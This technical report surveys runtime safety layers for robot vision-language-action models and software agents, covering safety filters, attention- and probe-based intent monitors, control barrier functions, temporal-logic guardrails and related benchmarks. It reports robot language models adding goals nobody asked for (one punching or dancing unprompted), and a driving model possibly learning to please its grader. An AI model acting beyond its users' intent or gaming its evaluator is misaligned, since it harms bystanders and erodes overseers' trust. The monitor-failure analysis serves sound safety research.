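# Keeping an action-producing model's intent within fixed safety boundaries while it operates

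## What the layer has to do

An action-producing model is an AI model whose output a machine carries out, either as robot motion or as operations in software, so its errors can cause collisions or delete files. One safeguard is a separate component between the model and the machine that checks each intended action against set limits and corrects or stops the action before it crosses them. "Alignment layer" is a convenient name for this component, though no standard system goes by that name. Researchers work on its parts under names such as safety filters, runtime monitors, guardrails and constrained training, mostly for robots and mostly since 2025.

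The robot models in that research are usually vision-language-action models, or VLAs. As Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, a VLA takes in text, images and data about the robot and outputs a series of robot actions, whereas a large language model takes in and outputs text. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use the architecture. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports Google DeepMind's claim that its recent VLA can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid.

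### A sponge, a basket and an obstacle

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran two such models on a robot arm. They instructed each model to put a sponge into a basket and placed an obstacle on the direct path. Each time a model runs, it receives the instruction, the state of the arm's joints and images from two cameras, one on the wrist. It returns a displacement and an opening width for the gripper.

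*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that do the conversion. A visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers that describe their content, a language model combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into robot commands. Mathematically, a VLA is a probability distribution π(a_t | o_≤t, l) over the action a at time t, given the observations o up to that time and the instruction l. Training raises the probability of whatever action a human demonstrator took in the recorded situation, and this objective has no term for collisions. In the ordinary demonstrations that Huang and colleagues recorded, obstacles stood on the table but never in the way, so the demonstrators never had to go around one. Both models, trained on those demonstrations and run without any safeguard, hit the obstacle in all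 20 attempts.

Most current VLAs predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot executes part of it before the model runs again on fresh images. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used chunks of ten actions, which cover half a second, and queried the model again after the robot had executed five. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) calls the number of actions predicted the prediction horizon and the number executed the execution horizon. A shorter execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner to a change in the scene, but it requires more computation and creates more joins between separately generated chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) illustrates a conflict at one such join, where the old chunk leads above an obstacle and the new one leads below it. An arm that simply averaged the two could head for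 the obstacle itself.

The arm acts on old information between queries. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which the model takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions and each action lasts 20 milliseconds. The first action is based on images that are 100 milliseconds old, the second on images 120 milliseconds old, and the third on images 140 milliseconds old. New images do not change the sequence unless something interrupts it. Some robots also keep moving while the model computes. On the mobile robot in *Pixel* (2026), the next few queued actions are already committed when a new prediction starts, because the robot will have executed them by the time the prediction arrives.

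Software agents run the same loop as the arm, but with tool calls instead of motions. The model outputs a structured request, such as one to delete a file, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next request. The two cases have begun to overlap. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reported that in September 2026 the company Robocurve controlled a pair of robot arms with general language models, which received camera images and set the arms' positions through tool calls.

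### Intent, boundary and layer

Generated intent is what the model's output shows it is about to do: an action chunk, a written plan or a tool call. The term implies nothing about mental states. In the sponge case, the intent is a few displacements and gripper widths, and adding up the displacements shows where the gripper will go.

A safety boundary is the line between permitted and forbidden states or actions. For a software agent, the boundary is mostly its authority scope, the set of operations it has permission to perform. The permitted states form the safe set, which control engineers write as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state and h is a margin that is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary, and negative beyond it. For the sponge task, Huang and colleagues approximate the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids, and h measures the separation between them.

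A boundary is fixed if the model may not change its rule. That does not mean the forbidden region stays put. Take the rule "keep half a metre clear of people", and let p(t) be the position of the nearest person at time t. Then

h(x, t) = ‖x − p(t)‖ − 0.5

and the 0.5 never changes, while p(t) changes whenever somebody takes a step. An arm that has not moved at all can end up outside the safe set because a person walked towards it. So even a rule that nobody ever edits needs constant sensing, and a layer can hold the right rule and still enforce it in the wrong place.

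The alignment layer compares generated intent with the safety boundary during operation and acts on the difference. Its most common form is the safety filter, which passes safe actions unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the alignment layer should sit outside the model, with one part that monitors and another that intervenes. The intervening part has two gates, one for plans and one for motor commands. The paper argues that a filter that measures distances cannot infer that handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and that a language model that could infer this is too slow to prevent a collision. It places the layer outside the model because, it argues, safety training improves typical behaviour but leaves nothing to stop an unsafe command from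 reaching the motors when the model behaves atypically. This is a position paper and does not measure how well the design works.

### How often success hides a violation

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement so far of how badly current models need such a layer. It uses two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), and scores each recorded run for safety as well as success, without changing the tasks or the definition of success. A run is unsafe if it breaks any rule that applies to its task. The main rules forbid applying a contact force above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, and letting the arm touch itself. A rule does not apply if the task requires breaking it, so a bottle may tilt as it is placed in a wine rack.

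Fifteen of the eighteen tabletop models succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke a rule in 18 to 28% of them. In the kitchens, 38 to 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchens, at 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine on safety.

On the long tabletop tasks, Bolla found that π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 88.0% of episodes and that 70.5% were free of violations. SafeVLA-Bench reported nearly the same figures, 88.5% and 69.5%. Bolla used the same simulator and almost the same thresholds (his tilt limit on these tasks was 30 degrees), so the agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the thresholds are right.

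The gap between successes and safe successes looks real in the kitchens, but on the tabletop it depends heavily on the thresholds. When Fan and colleagues relaxed all the thresholds together, to 500 newtons, 50 millimetres and 30 degrees among others, the average share of successes that were unsafe fell from 19.6% to 2.4% on the tabletop and from 45.9% to 19.0% in the kitchens. Those limits are very lenient, since they let a robot shove a neighbouring object by almost five centimetres. Many of the force violations also last only one 50-millisecond control step, and the simulator's peak forces are partly artefacts of how it computes contact. Counting only force violations of at least two steps still leaves 26 to 46% of the kitchen successes unsafe. The evidence from a real arm is thin. It consists of 40 runs of one model, which one of the researchers labelled from video. Of the 26 successes,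 4 were unsafe because the object slipped or fell before its release.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will close the gap without a layer. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a second benchmark that separates safe from unsafe success, found every model it tested unsafe, but the stronger ones were less so and tended to have fewer unsafe successes. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, however, success rose from 43.1% to 81.9% across five models run on the same starting conditions, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52%. Training directly on safety labels raised π0.5's share of safe runs from 85.0 to 90.8% on one set of tabletop tasks, but another safeguard would still have to catch the remaining unsafe runs, about one in eleven.

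A layer may not catch all rule violations. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule. The rule may be too strict for that task, or the task may be nearly impossible without breaking it. In the second case, a layer that enforced the rule would stop the work.

### Six tasks in order

For each chunk, a layer on the sponge robot has to do the following.

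1. Read the intent. The layer turns the chunk into the path that the gripper, the sponge and the rest of the arm will follow. It has to be the path the robot will really execute, including any actions already committed from the previous chunk.

2. Express the boundary in the same terms. "Do not hit anything" is a sentence and the chunk is a list of displacements. Somebody or something has to convert the sentence into a region of space around this particular obstacle, where it stands now.

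3. Compare the two. The layer can check the next action only, which is quick, or the whole chunk, which shows trouble earlier but relies on a prediction of how the scene will change.

4. Correct or refuse. A small correction bends the path around the obstacle; control barrier functions, a common method, do this by limiting how fast the arm may approach the boundary. The layer can also pick another chunk, or use a fallback, a simple prepared action such as stopping or lifting the arm.

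5. Finish before the robot executes the action. Bolla built a layer that rehearsed each chunk in an exact copy of the simulator. Whenever the first chunk turned out to be unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 seconds on his hardware, and the robot executes only a quarter of a second of motion per decision. His simulation could wait for the answer, but a person walking past a real arm would not.

6. Leave the model able to continue. A correction puts the arm somewhere the model did not send it, and the next chunk has to start from there. When Huang and colleagues added a filter to π0.5, the collisions stopped, but the sponge reached the basket in only 1 of 20 attempts, against 6 of 20 (all with a collision) without the filter. Their other model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, showed no such drop on this task, going from 7 to 8.

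### Three kinds of failure

Kim and colleagues sort robot safety by what is at stake: physical limits, whether the decision makes sense, or people's expectations. This report instead sorts failures by which part of the comparison broke, which is more useful for following how a layer fails while it runs. The categories below are the report's own, not an established taxonomy.

The layer can misread the intent if it checks only the next displacement, which may be harmless even though the end of the chunk swings the sponge into the obstacle. It can also misread the intent by approving a chunk while the robot is still executing the end of the previous one.

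The layer's version of the boundary can be wrong or out of date. The camera may miss part of an obstacle, or somebody may move the obstacle after the layer has located it. Some designs cannot handle the second case. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Model Already Knows* that existing filters for VLAs use a separate vision-language model to locate obstacles, and that this model is too slow to run in the control loop. Such a filter can locate obstacles only once, at the start of the episode, and cannot track any that move afterwards.

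The model's intent and the safety boundary can stay in conflict even when the layer detects both correctly. Suppose a robot arm is moving a sponge to a basket and an obstacle blocks the direct path. The model proposes that path, the filter pushes the arm aside, and the model's next chunk of actions heads for the obstacle again. The arm avoids a collision, but the sponge never reaches the basket. Better sensing does not help, because the layer's picture of the scene is already correct. Either the model has to produce a different path or the layer has to supply one.

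A check that finishes too late fits the existing categories, because either the arm has moved on and the layer has checked an intent that no longer exists, or the scene has changed and the boundary is out of date.

These failures can look identical to an observer. When an arm stops moving in front of an obstacle, the layer may have misclassified a harmless chunk as dangerous, the ellipsoid may be twice as large as it should be, or the model may keep proposing the one path it learned. Telling these causes apart requires a record of what the model proposed, where the layer placed the boundary and what it changed.

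## Reading what the model intends

A safety layer can read generated intent from four signals: the next action, the whole action chunk, a written plan if the model produces one, and the model's internal activations. Reading intent is difficult mostly because the signals that reach furthest ahead tend to be the least closely connected to what the arm then does.

### Motion without a purpose

The next action is the signal closest to the motors. In Park and colleagues' filter, each action consists of six numbers for the gripper's displacement and rotation, plus a command to open or close it, and covers a twentieth of a second. A chunk holds the same kind of information for a longer period.

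Neither signal describes the whole arm. A separate controller computes how the joints must turn to position the gripper, so the model's output doesn't include the elbow's path. Park and colleagues' filter protects only the gripper, and they report occasional collisions at the elbow and upper arm.

Motion also doesn't show the purpose of an action. For example, an arm might carry a knife towards a person's open hand and then open the gripper. The displacements and gripper widths can be identical whether the handle or the blade points at the hand, so a layer that checks only motion has to pass both handovers or stop both. To tell them apart, it needs information about what the object is, how the gripper holds it and what the movement is for.

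Every ordinary grasp raises a milder version of this problem. The arm should touch only the object it is picking up, but the first few displacements don't show which object that is. The layer can't rely on the user's instruction to identify the target, because the arm does not always follow it. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model made grasping movements for a salad dressing that was no longer in the scene, and it moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was a string of random letters. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a lunch-packing task with a red block in place of the red apple. Even in an uncluttered scene, π0.5 correctly rejected the block in 85% of trials.

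### A plan the arm may not follow

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move. The plan names objects and purposes and can cover many chunks, and a language model can check it against a rule such as "never hand over a knife blade first". However, the arm may not follow the plan that the layer approved.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, define this gap as the misalignment between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it. Their example is a model that plans to pick up the soup and then picks up the cream cheese. In symbols, the quantity to minimise is

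L = −E[R(o, ℓ)]

where ℓ is the plan, o is what the cameras record while the robot acts, and R measures whether those images satisfy the plan. The average E runs over the model's possible actions and their possible results. Ordinary training, which rewards imitation, has no such term. On familiar tasks, the plans of one model in the study were correct every time, and most of the failures came from the actions.

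To close the gap, Wu and colleagues retrained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on demonstrations that Google's Gemini had divided into steps and labelled in words. Whenever the retrained model writes a new step, it also generates ten candidate action sequences, each lasting until the model would next write a step. Ten copies of the simulator run the sequences in parallel. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, then receives the first image of the episode, the final images from one candidate and the text of the step, and judges whether the candidate achieved the step. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

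The table gives the success rates of the model trained on the largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Bystander objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

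The check can only choose among the candidates it gets. On the new combinations, a model trained on the smallest dataset went from 18% to 16%, and two of the thirteen combinations stayed at 4% even with the largest dataset. The predictions were unrealistically good because they came from the same simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a digital replica of the scene. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, but running the queries in the background kept the average at 347 milliseconds per step.

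None of this checks safety. GPT-4o receives only the start and end of each sequence, so one that knocks a glass over on the way to the soup can pass. A dangerous plan can also pass, and the method would then make the arm carry it out more reliably. Choosing candidates for safety requires a separate safety check on each one.

Agreement between plan and action can also be a coincidence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a driving model's decisions from reasoning that reflects how the model reached them. They argue that agreement is necessary for the latter but does not prove it, because the model may compute its action without using the text. Their models write a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, then output a trajectory. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany,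 a model trained only for accurate trajectories named a manoeuvre that fitted its justification 95.5% of the time. Its trajectory fitted the text less often, matching the named manoeuvre in 73.6% of cases and the justification in 59.1%. In one scene where the researchers had added a cyclist, the model wrote that the car should slow down but output a trajectory that sped up.

Rewarding consistency during training raised the rate from 59.1% to 71.1% but slightly reduced accuracy. The model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly, because Gemini both judged these rates and labelled the data for the critic that assigned the rewards.

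How much this matters depends on when the layer checks. If it compares each finished chunk with the plan, it can catch a mismatch regardless of how the model produced either. If it instead approves the plan once and lets the next thirty chunks run, it relies on the plan to govern the motion.

### When two models share the work

Many commercial robots use separate models for interpretation and execution. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: Unitree's G1 and Go2, AgiBot's X2 and Booster's K1. A large language model interprets what the user says and outputs a reply, a command, or both. The manufacturer's software matches the command to a stored skill, and small models and controllers move the robot. This gives three intents to compare: what the user wanted, how the large model interpreted it, and how the execution side interpreted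 the large model's output.

The study traces misalignment to two sources. In "mind misalignment", the large model departs from the user's intent and the execution side follows it. The large model may misinterpret a remark, for example by taking the mention of a place as a request to go there. It may also understand the remark but add a goal of its own, which the study calls hallucinated completion, as when a comment about music leads to a dance. In "model-collaboration misalignment", the large model understands the user correctly but the execution side misinterprets its output. For example, when a user asked the G1 for program code that happened to contain the name of a punching motion, the large model wrote the code as text, but the robot threw a punch.

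To measure this, the researchers built a program that generated inputs containing no explicit request for action and sent them to the robots. They recorded the reactions with cameras, microphones and, where possible, the robot's own logs, and replayed promising inputs in fresh sessions. Over 133,400 executions they found 1,240 distinct cases of hallucinated completion, 70 of misinterpretation and 78 of faulty translation between the models. The program was designed to provoke failures and favored the kinds of input that had already caused them, so these counts are not failure rates for everyday use. Nearly half of the cases (658 of 1,388) also come from a Gemini planner that the researchers installed on the two Unitree robots. Excluding those cases hardly changes the proportions, and hallucinated completion makes up 91% of the remainder. The number of cases also depended heavily on the robot's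 configured personality. With the same 19 actions available, the K1 produced no cases under one persona and 140 under another.

A layer that compared the large model's command with the robot's motion could detect only the 78 translation cases. In the other 94%, the motion matched the command, but the command didn't match what the user wanted. To catch those, the layer needs access to the user's own words, or a boundary that applies whatever the reason for the motion.

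The layer's position also matters. The Go2 normally asks for confirmation before it leaps forward, but only if the large model recognises the request. When the leap arises further down the chain, the robot doesn't ask. A check placed after the translation would detect the leap wherever it arose.

Reading commands at that point also reveals more than watching the robot. On the G1, motion capture registered only 831 of 1,783 commanded actions. Most of the others failed because the robot was in the wrong state. For example, it couldn't follow a command to walk while it was sitting, but it would have walked if it had been standing.

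### Attention as a pointer to the target

Internal signals might show which object the arm is going for when its motion does not. VLAs are built on transformers, networks that contain many small units called attention heads. When π0.5 computes an action, each head assigns every patch of the camera image a weight, which sets how much that patch counts. Park and colleagues logged all the heads during four episodes and found that a few put much of their weight on the object the arm was approaching or, once it was carrying something, on the destination. Their filter uses the best of these heads to identify the target, removes that object from the list of obstacles, and protects the gripper from collisions with everything else.

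At every step, the filter locates each movable object in the image and adds up the attention that falls on it. An object that covers a third of a patch gets a third of the patch's weight. Single frames are noisy, so the filter sums over the last K frames and divides by the area that the object covers:

d_i = (attention on object i over K frames) / (image area of object i over K frames)

Without the division, a large or nearby object could rank first on size alone. The object with the highest d becomes the target only if its d exceeds the next highest by a set margin. Otherwise every object stays on the list. A control barrier function then adjusts the action where necessary. Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the model has already done most of the computation. The whole filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per control step.

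Park and colleagues tested the filter with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles, and created a further level in which the obstacles move. For comparison, they built a filter that receives the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The figures below are averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Obstacles | Filter | Success | Collision | Safe success |
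|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | 56.4% | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| Static | Fixed position | 70.4% | 20.8% | 59.4% |
| Static | Attention-guided | 69.3% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed position | 63.5% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Moving | Attention-guided | 69.1% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The result with moving obstacles is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the value of attention, because only the attention-guided filter updates the obstacles' positions at every step. Those updates could account for most of the difference. The tests with static obstacles give a better measure of the drawback of reading intent from attention. The arm collided somewhat more often with the attention-guided filter, and in the long tasks with an obstacle in its path it collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the comparison filter. Camera error explains part of that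 gap, because the comparison filter had perfect positions. Park and colleagues don't report how often their filter picked the right target.

The effect of a wrong pick depends on where the arm goes. If the attention is on a glass while the arm heads for the sponge, the glass loses its protection and the sponge becomes an obstacle. The filter then pushes the arm away from the sponge but does nothing to keep it off the glass. If the attention and the arm both settle on the glass, the filter permits the grasp, because it has access only to the model's target, not the user's. The margin helps only when the attention does not clearly favor one object. In that case, the filter treats the sponge as an obstacle as well, and the worst outcome is usually that the arm cannot finish its task.

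In π0.5, the model that the filter was tested on, attention can be on one object while the arm moves to another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. The attention from the object's name in the instruction followed the object to its new place, but the arm reached it in only 42 of 200 episodes. The arm mostly went to where the object had stood during training, which now held something else. A filter that relied on this attention would therefore protect the wrong object.

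Park and colleagues' filter uses a different kind of attention, from the action being computed to the image, and here the evidence is less direct. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which the instruction influences the action without passing through the image, the arm reached the moved object more than twice as often (64 episodes instead of 29, on a stricter count), but the attention from the actions to that object barely changed. Similar attention can therefore accompany different destinations. The single head in the filter may be more reliable, but it was selected on four episodes of a familiar kind, in which the named object was presumably in the place the arm had learned to reach, so its selection doesn't settle the matter. *VLA-Trace* (2026) adds that the attention behind an action covers the gripper and arm as well as the object, and that π0.5 spreads it widely. An object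 close to the gripper could therefore receive attention without being the target.

Park and colleagues also found that attention early in an episode predicts whether the task will succeed. In the 80 long episodes they recorded, a randomly chosen success had a higher density of attention on the target than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. This makes attention a useful warning signal, but it also suggests that the filter chooses targets least reliably in episodes that are already going wrong.

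A cautious design would compare the object identified by the model's attention with the object the action chunk is moving toward, and keep both on the obstacle list if they differ. This would cause more grasps to stall.

### Probes of hidden states

A safety layer can also read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one stage of the network to the next. It does this with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some fact from those numbers. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) applied probes to each of 33 hidden layers in OpenVLA. Most of the facts concerned the scene, such as whether one object was behind another, but a few concerned the action, including which object the arm should move towards.

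*Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a probe as part of a safety layer. The researchers train the probe on successful runs to predict which object the model intends to grasp. During operation, the probe and attention maps monitor the model using little computation, and the system runs more demanding safeguards only when these monitors find a violation, a mismatched target or an uncertain execution. In simulation, this improved running time by up to 40% compared with a safeguarded model that does not adapt. That figure does not measure how often the probe identifies the right object, and the more demanding safeguards would stay off if a mismatch were missed.

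Other work uses probes to predict or correct task failures. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared several internal signals of π0.5 and found that the best predictor of failure was the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of the next movement. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a probe to locate the objects that matter for the task and steers the arm away from places where it has repeatedly failed. The method raised one model's success rate from 69.6% to 74.1% on a benchmark with altered lighting, camera angles and starting positions. It detects failed grasps from the movements of the gripper and arm, not from the probe.

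A probe trained on successful runs may not read intent. In those runs, the arm grasps the object the user named, so the probe can score well by detecting the name without learning anything about where the arm will go. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the target could still be identified from the hidden states while the arm reached for another object. A more informative test would use runs in which the arm goes to the wrong place and measure how often the probe predicts the object the gripper closes on.

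## Turning a safety rule into a limit a machine can check

Suppose the layer has correctly identified the model's intent, which is to move a cup of water across a desk with a robot arm. The rule is "keep liquids away from the laptop". To check the arm's path against this rule, the layer needs a test that takes a position and returns a number. Whoever writes that test must decide what the rule leaves open, such as whether a closed bottle counts as a liquid, how far "away" is, and whether 30 centimetres above the keyboard is as safe as 30 centimetres beside it.

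The test can be a distance around a detected object, a formula in temporal logic, or a score that a network learns from images of failures.

### A distance around the laptop

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates the steps from a camera image to a distance. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and identifies the one object most likely to obstruct the arm. A detector draws a box around that object, and depth cameras on two sides turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards the farthest fifth of the points as noise, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, as in the sponge task.

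Hu and colleagues prove that, given those ellipsoids, a gripper that starts clear of the obstacle will never hit it. The proof assumes that the vision-language model named the right object and that each ellipsoid fully encloses the real object. Discarding a fifth of the points makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because some of them may belong to a handle.

In tests on SafeLIBERO, which Hu and colleagues created, π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes without this VLSA filter and in 77.9% with it. They attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, badly placed boxes, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm that had no ellipsoid. In the runs they plotted, h never fell below zero, but this doesn't rule out collisions, because h measures the distance to the fitted ellipsoid and can stay positive while the gripper knocks over the real object.

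A fixed minimum distance also works poorly for the laptop rule. With a limit of 10 centimetres, the arm could still carry the cup 20 centimetres above the keyboard. A limit large enough to prevent that would also keep a dry sponge off much of the desk. The VLSA filter might not protect the laptop at all, because its prompt is designed to identify an object that obstructs the motion, and a spill can endanger a laptop that isn't in the way.

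### A region that depends on the cargo

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cup of water and a laptop. The paper calls a limit semantic if it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are. The system builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images, then asks GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and each object on the map. For the cup and the laptop, GPT-4o answers "above" (an unsafe position), "caution" and "constrained rotation".

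The software converts each answer into something the filter can compute. For "above", it copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. The forbidden region is then a column standing on the laptop. A function g equals 1 on the surface and more than 1 outside it, so the margin is

h(x) = g(x) − 1

where x is the position of the gripper. "Caution" lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach the column; in one demonstration, it cut the permitted speed at any given margin to a quarter. "Constrained rotation" adds a penalty for tilting the cup. A penalty is weaker than a limit, because the filter can accept some tilt in exchange for something else. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers the column but not a spill caused by tipping the cup. With a dry sponge in the gripper, none of these restrictions apply and the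 arm may cross the laptop.

Brunke and colleagues tested the semantic filter on a real robot arm that a person steered remotely. With a cup of water, a laptop and some books, the arm violated at least one limit 59.4% of the time without a filter and 41.9% of the time with a filter that prevented only collisions and breaches of the arm's own limits. It violated no limits in any of the 40 trajectories they ran with the semantic filter, including those with these objects.

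However, they counted violations against the limits that GPT-4o had generated. If GPT-4o had overlooked the laptop, the arm could have carried water over it and still recorded zero violations. A separate test compared GPT-4o's limits with more than 50 correct ones. When the researchers asked for all the limits at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of the limits it produced were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, the figures rose to 99% and 60%.

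The 99% matters more for safety, since a missing limit leaves the laptop unprotected. But two in five of the generated limits were unnecessary and can restrict the arm needlessly. The figures may also be optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data.

### "Always", symbol by symbol

A region says where the cup may not go, but not when the rule applies or what ends it. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express both. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use a version called signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities and clock time. In this notation, the laptop rule could be

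G_[0,T] (dist(cup, laptop) ≥ d)

G stands for "globally" and means "always". The subscript [0,T] means the rule applies from now until T seconds from now. dist(cup, laptop) is the distance between the two objects at each moment, and d is the smallest distance allowed. If dist measures only horizontal distance, the formula also keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop.

The formula yields a number as well as a verdict. This number, the robustness, is the smallest margin in the period:

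ρ = min over t in [0,T] of (dist_t − d)

Suppose d is 30 centimetres and four successive measurements are 50, 34, 22 and 41 centimetres. The margins are 20, 4, −8 and 11, so ρ is −8 centimetres. The path breaks the rule by 8 centimetres.

An arrow means "if ... then", so G_[0,T] (the arm holds a liquid ⇒ dist ≥ d) doesn't restrict the arm when it holds the sponge. F means "eventually", and U means "until". In this logic, U also requires the event after "until" to happen within the stated period. If someone uses U to translate "keep the cup away until the lid is closed" and nobody closes the lid in that period, the robot has violated the formula even if the cup never moved.

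In Torshizi and colleagues' system, a vision-language model writes the formula from the instruction and a camera image. It may use only quantities from a fixed library, so that software can evaluate the result. The model therefore cannot express a rule about how full the cup is unless somebody has added that quantity to the library. The system attaches every "always" condition to each stage of the task, so the laptop rule still applies between picking up the cup and putting it down.

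Once the formula exists, software can check any recorded or predicted path against it. Enforcing the formula is harder. This system's controller balances robustness against following a planned path and moving smoothly, so it can allow a violation if those other terms outweigh robustness. On 49 simulated combinations of tasks and constraints, the system completed the task safely in 80% of attempts and broke a constraint in 20%. SmolVLA, a small VLA, completed the task safely in 14% and broke a constraint in 66%. The formulas may not explain the whole difference, because the system also plans its motions with conventional software instead of a VLA.

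For a robot that drives between rooms, the formula can refer to actions instead of distances. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, in which a language model translates general rules such as "do not harm others" into formulas for a particular building. The model receives the rules, a list of the commands the robot can execute, and a map of regions and objects. Its prompt includes the example

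G(!goto(region_1))

where the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. If the laptop is in that region and the robot is carrying coffee, this is a crude version of the laptop rule. RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and" and checks the robot's plan against the result.

RoboGuard uses linear temporal logic, which describes the order of steps but not their duration. The formula suggested in its prompt for rules about obstruction is G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a))), which means that whenever the robot goes to region a, it must eventually do something else. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot can block a doorway for an hour and still satisfy it.

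Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard outputs only plans that satisfy its formulas, whatever the robot's planner proposes. They add that safety then depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant. The failures in their tests came from translating the safety rules into formulas. The model missed formulas that involved complicated timing or subtle meanings, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The formulas also depend on the map. In one test the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no restriction about people until the robot had found one.

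### A margin learned from images

People can easily recognise a spill in a photograph, but writing a formula for whether a soft, open bag is about to spill its contents is hard. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) build a boundary from recorded camera images that people have labelled as safe or failed. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and another learns a margin ℓ that is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones.

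This margin detects a failure only when it has happened. A cup that has just left the gripper has not spilled yet, but no action can save it. The researchers therefore train a second score, V, that looks ahead:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state the robot reaches by taking action a in state s. V is the lowest margin the robot will have if it takes the safest available action from now on. A negative V means failure is unavoidable. This method of looking ahead is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and a filter that applies it to latent states is a latent safety filter.

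A yes-or-no classifier is a poor choice for ℓ if the filter is to make small corrections. Training pushes its scores for all safe images towards one value, say +1, and for all failed images towards −1. A state far from a spill and a state just short of one therefore both score close to +1, and V is similarly flat. Slightly different actions then get almost the same value, so the filter cannot use V to find the direction that leads away from danger. The score drops suddenly at the boundary, when a small correction may no longer be enough. In a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles, the classifier-based score rated all the sampled actions as similarly safe, whereas a smooth score rated about half of them as less safe.

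Nakamura and colleagues also derive a limit on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of V and ℓ, L_f limits how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. The result holds if γL_f is less than 1, in which case a gently sloping margin prevents sudden jumps in V. Because the result is only an upper limit, it does not prove that a steep margin must produce a steep V. The evidence for that comes from the simulation.

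Their remedy, which needs no new labels, adds a penalty during training when the margin's slope between safe and failed examples strays from a chosen value. In the car simulation, this reduced the average largest jump between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and the margin still separated safe from failed states about as well as before. They also train V on the actions the robot's ordinary model takes, not just on very safe ones, because the filter has to judge those ordinary actions.

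They then tested the filters on a real arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. Each row of the table covers 60 attempts.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a safe policy near danger | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the action, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
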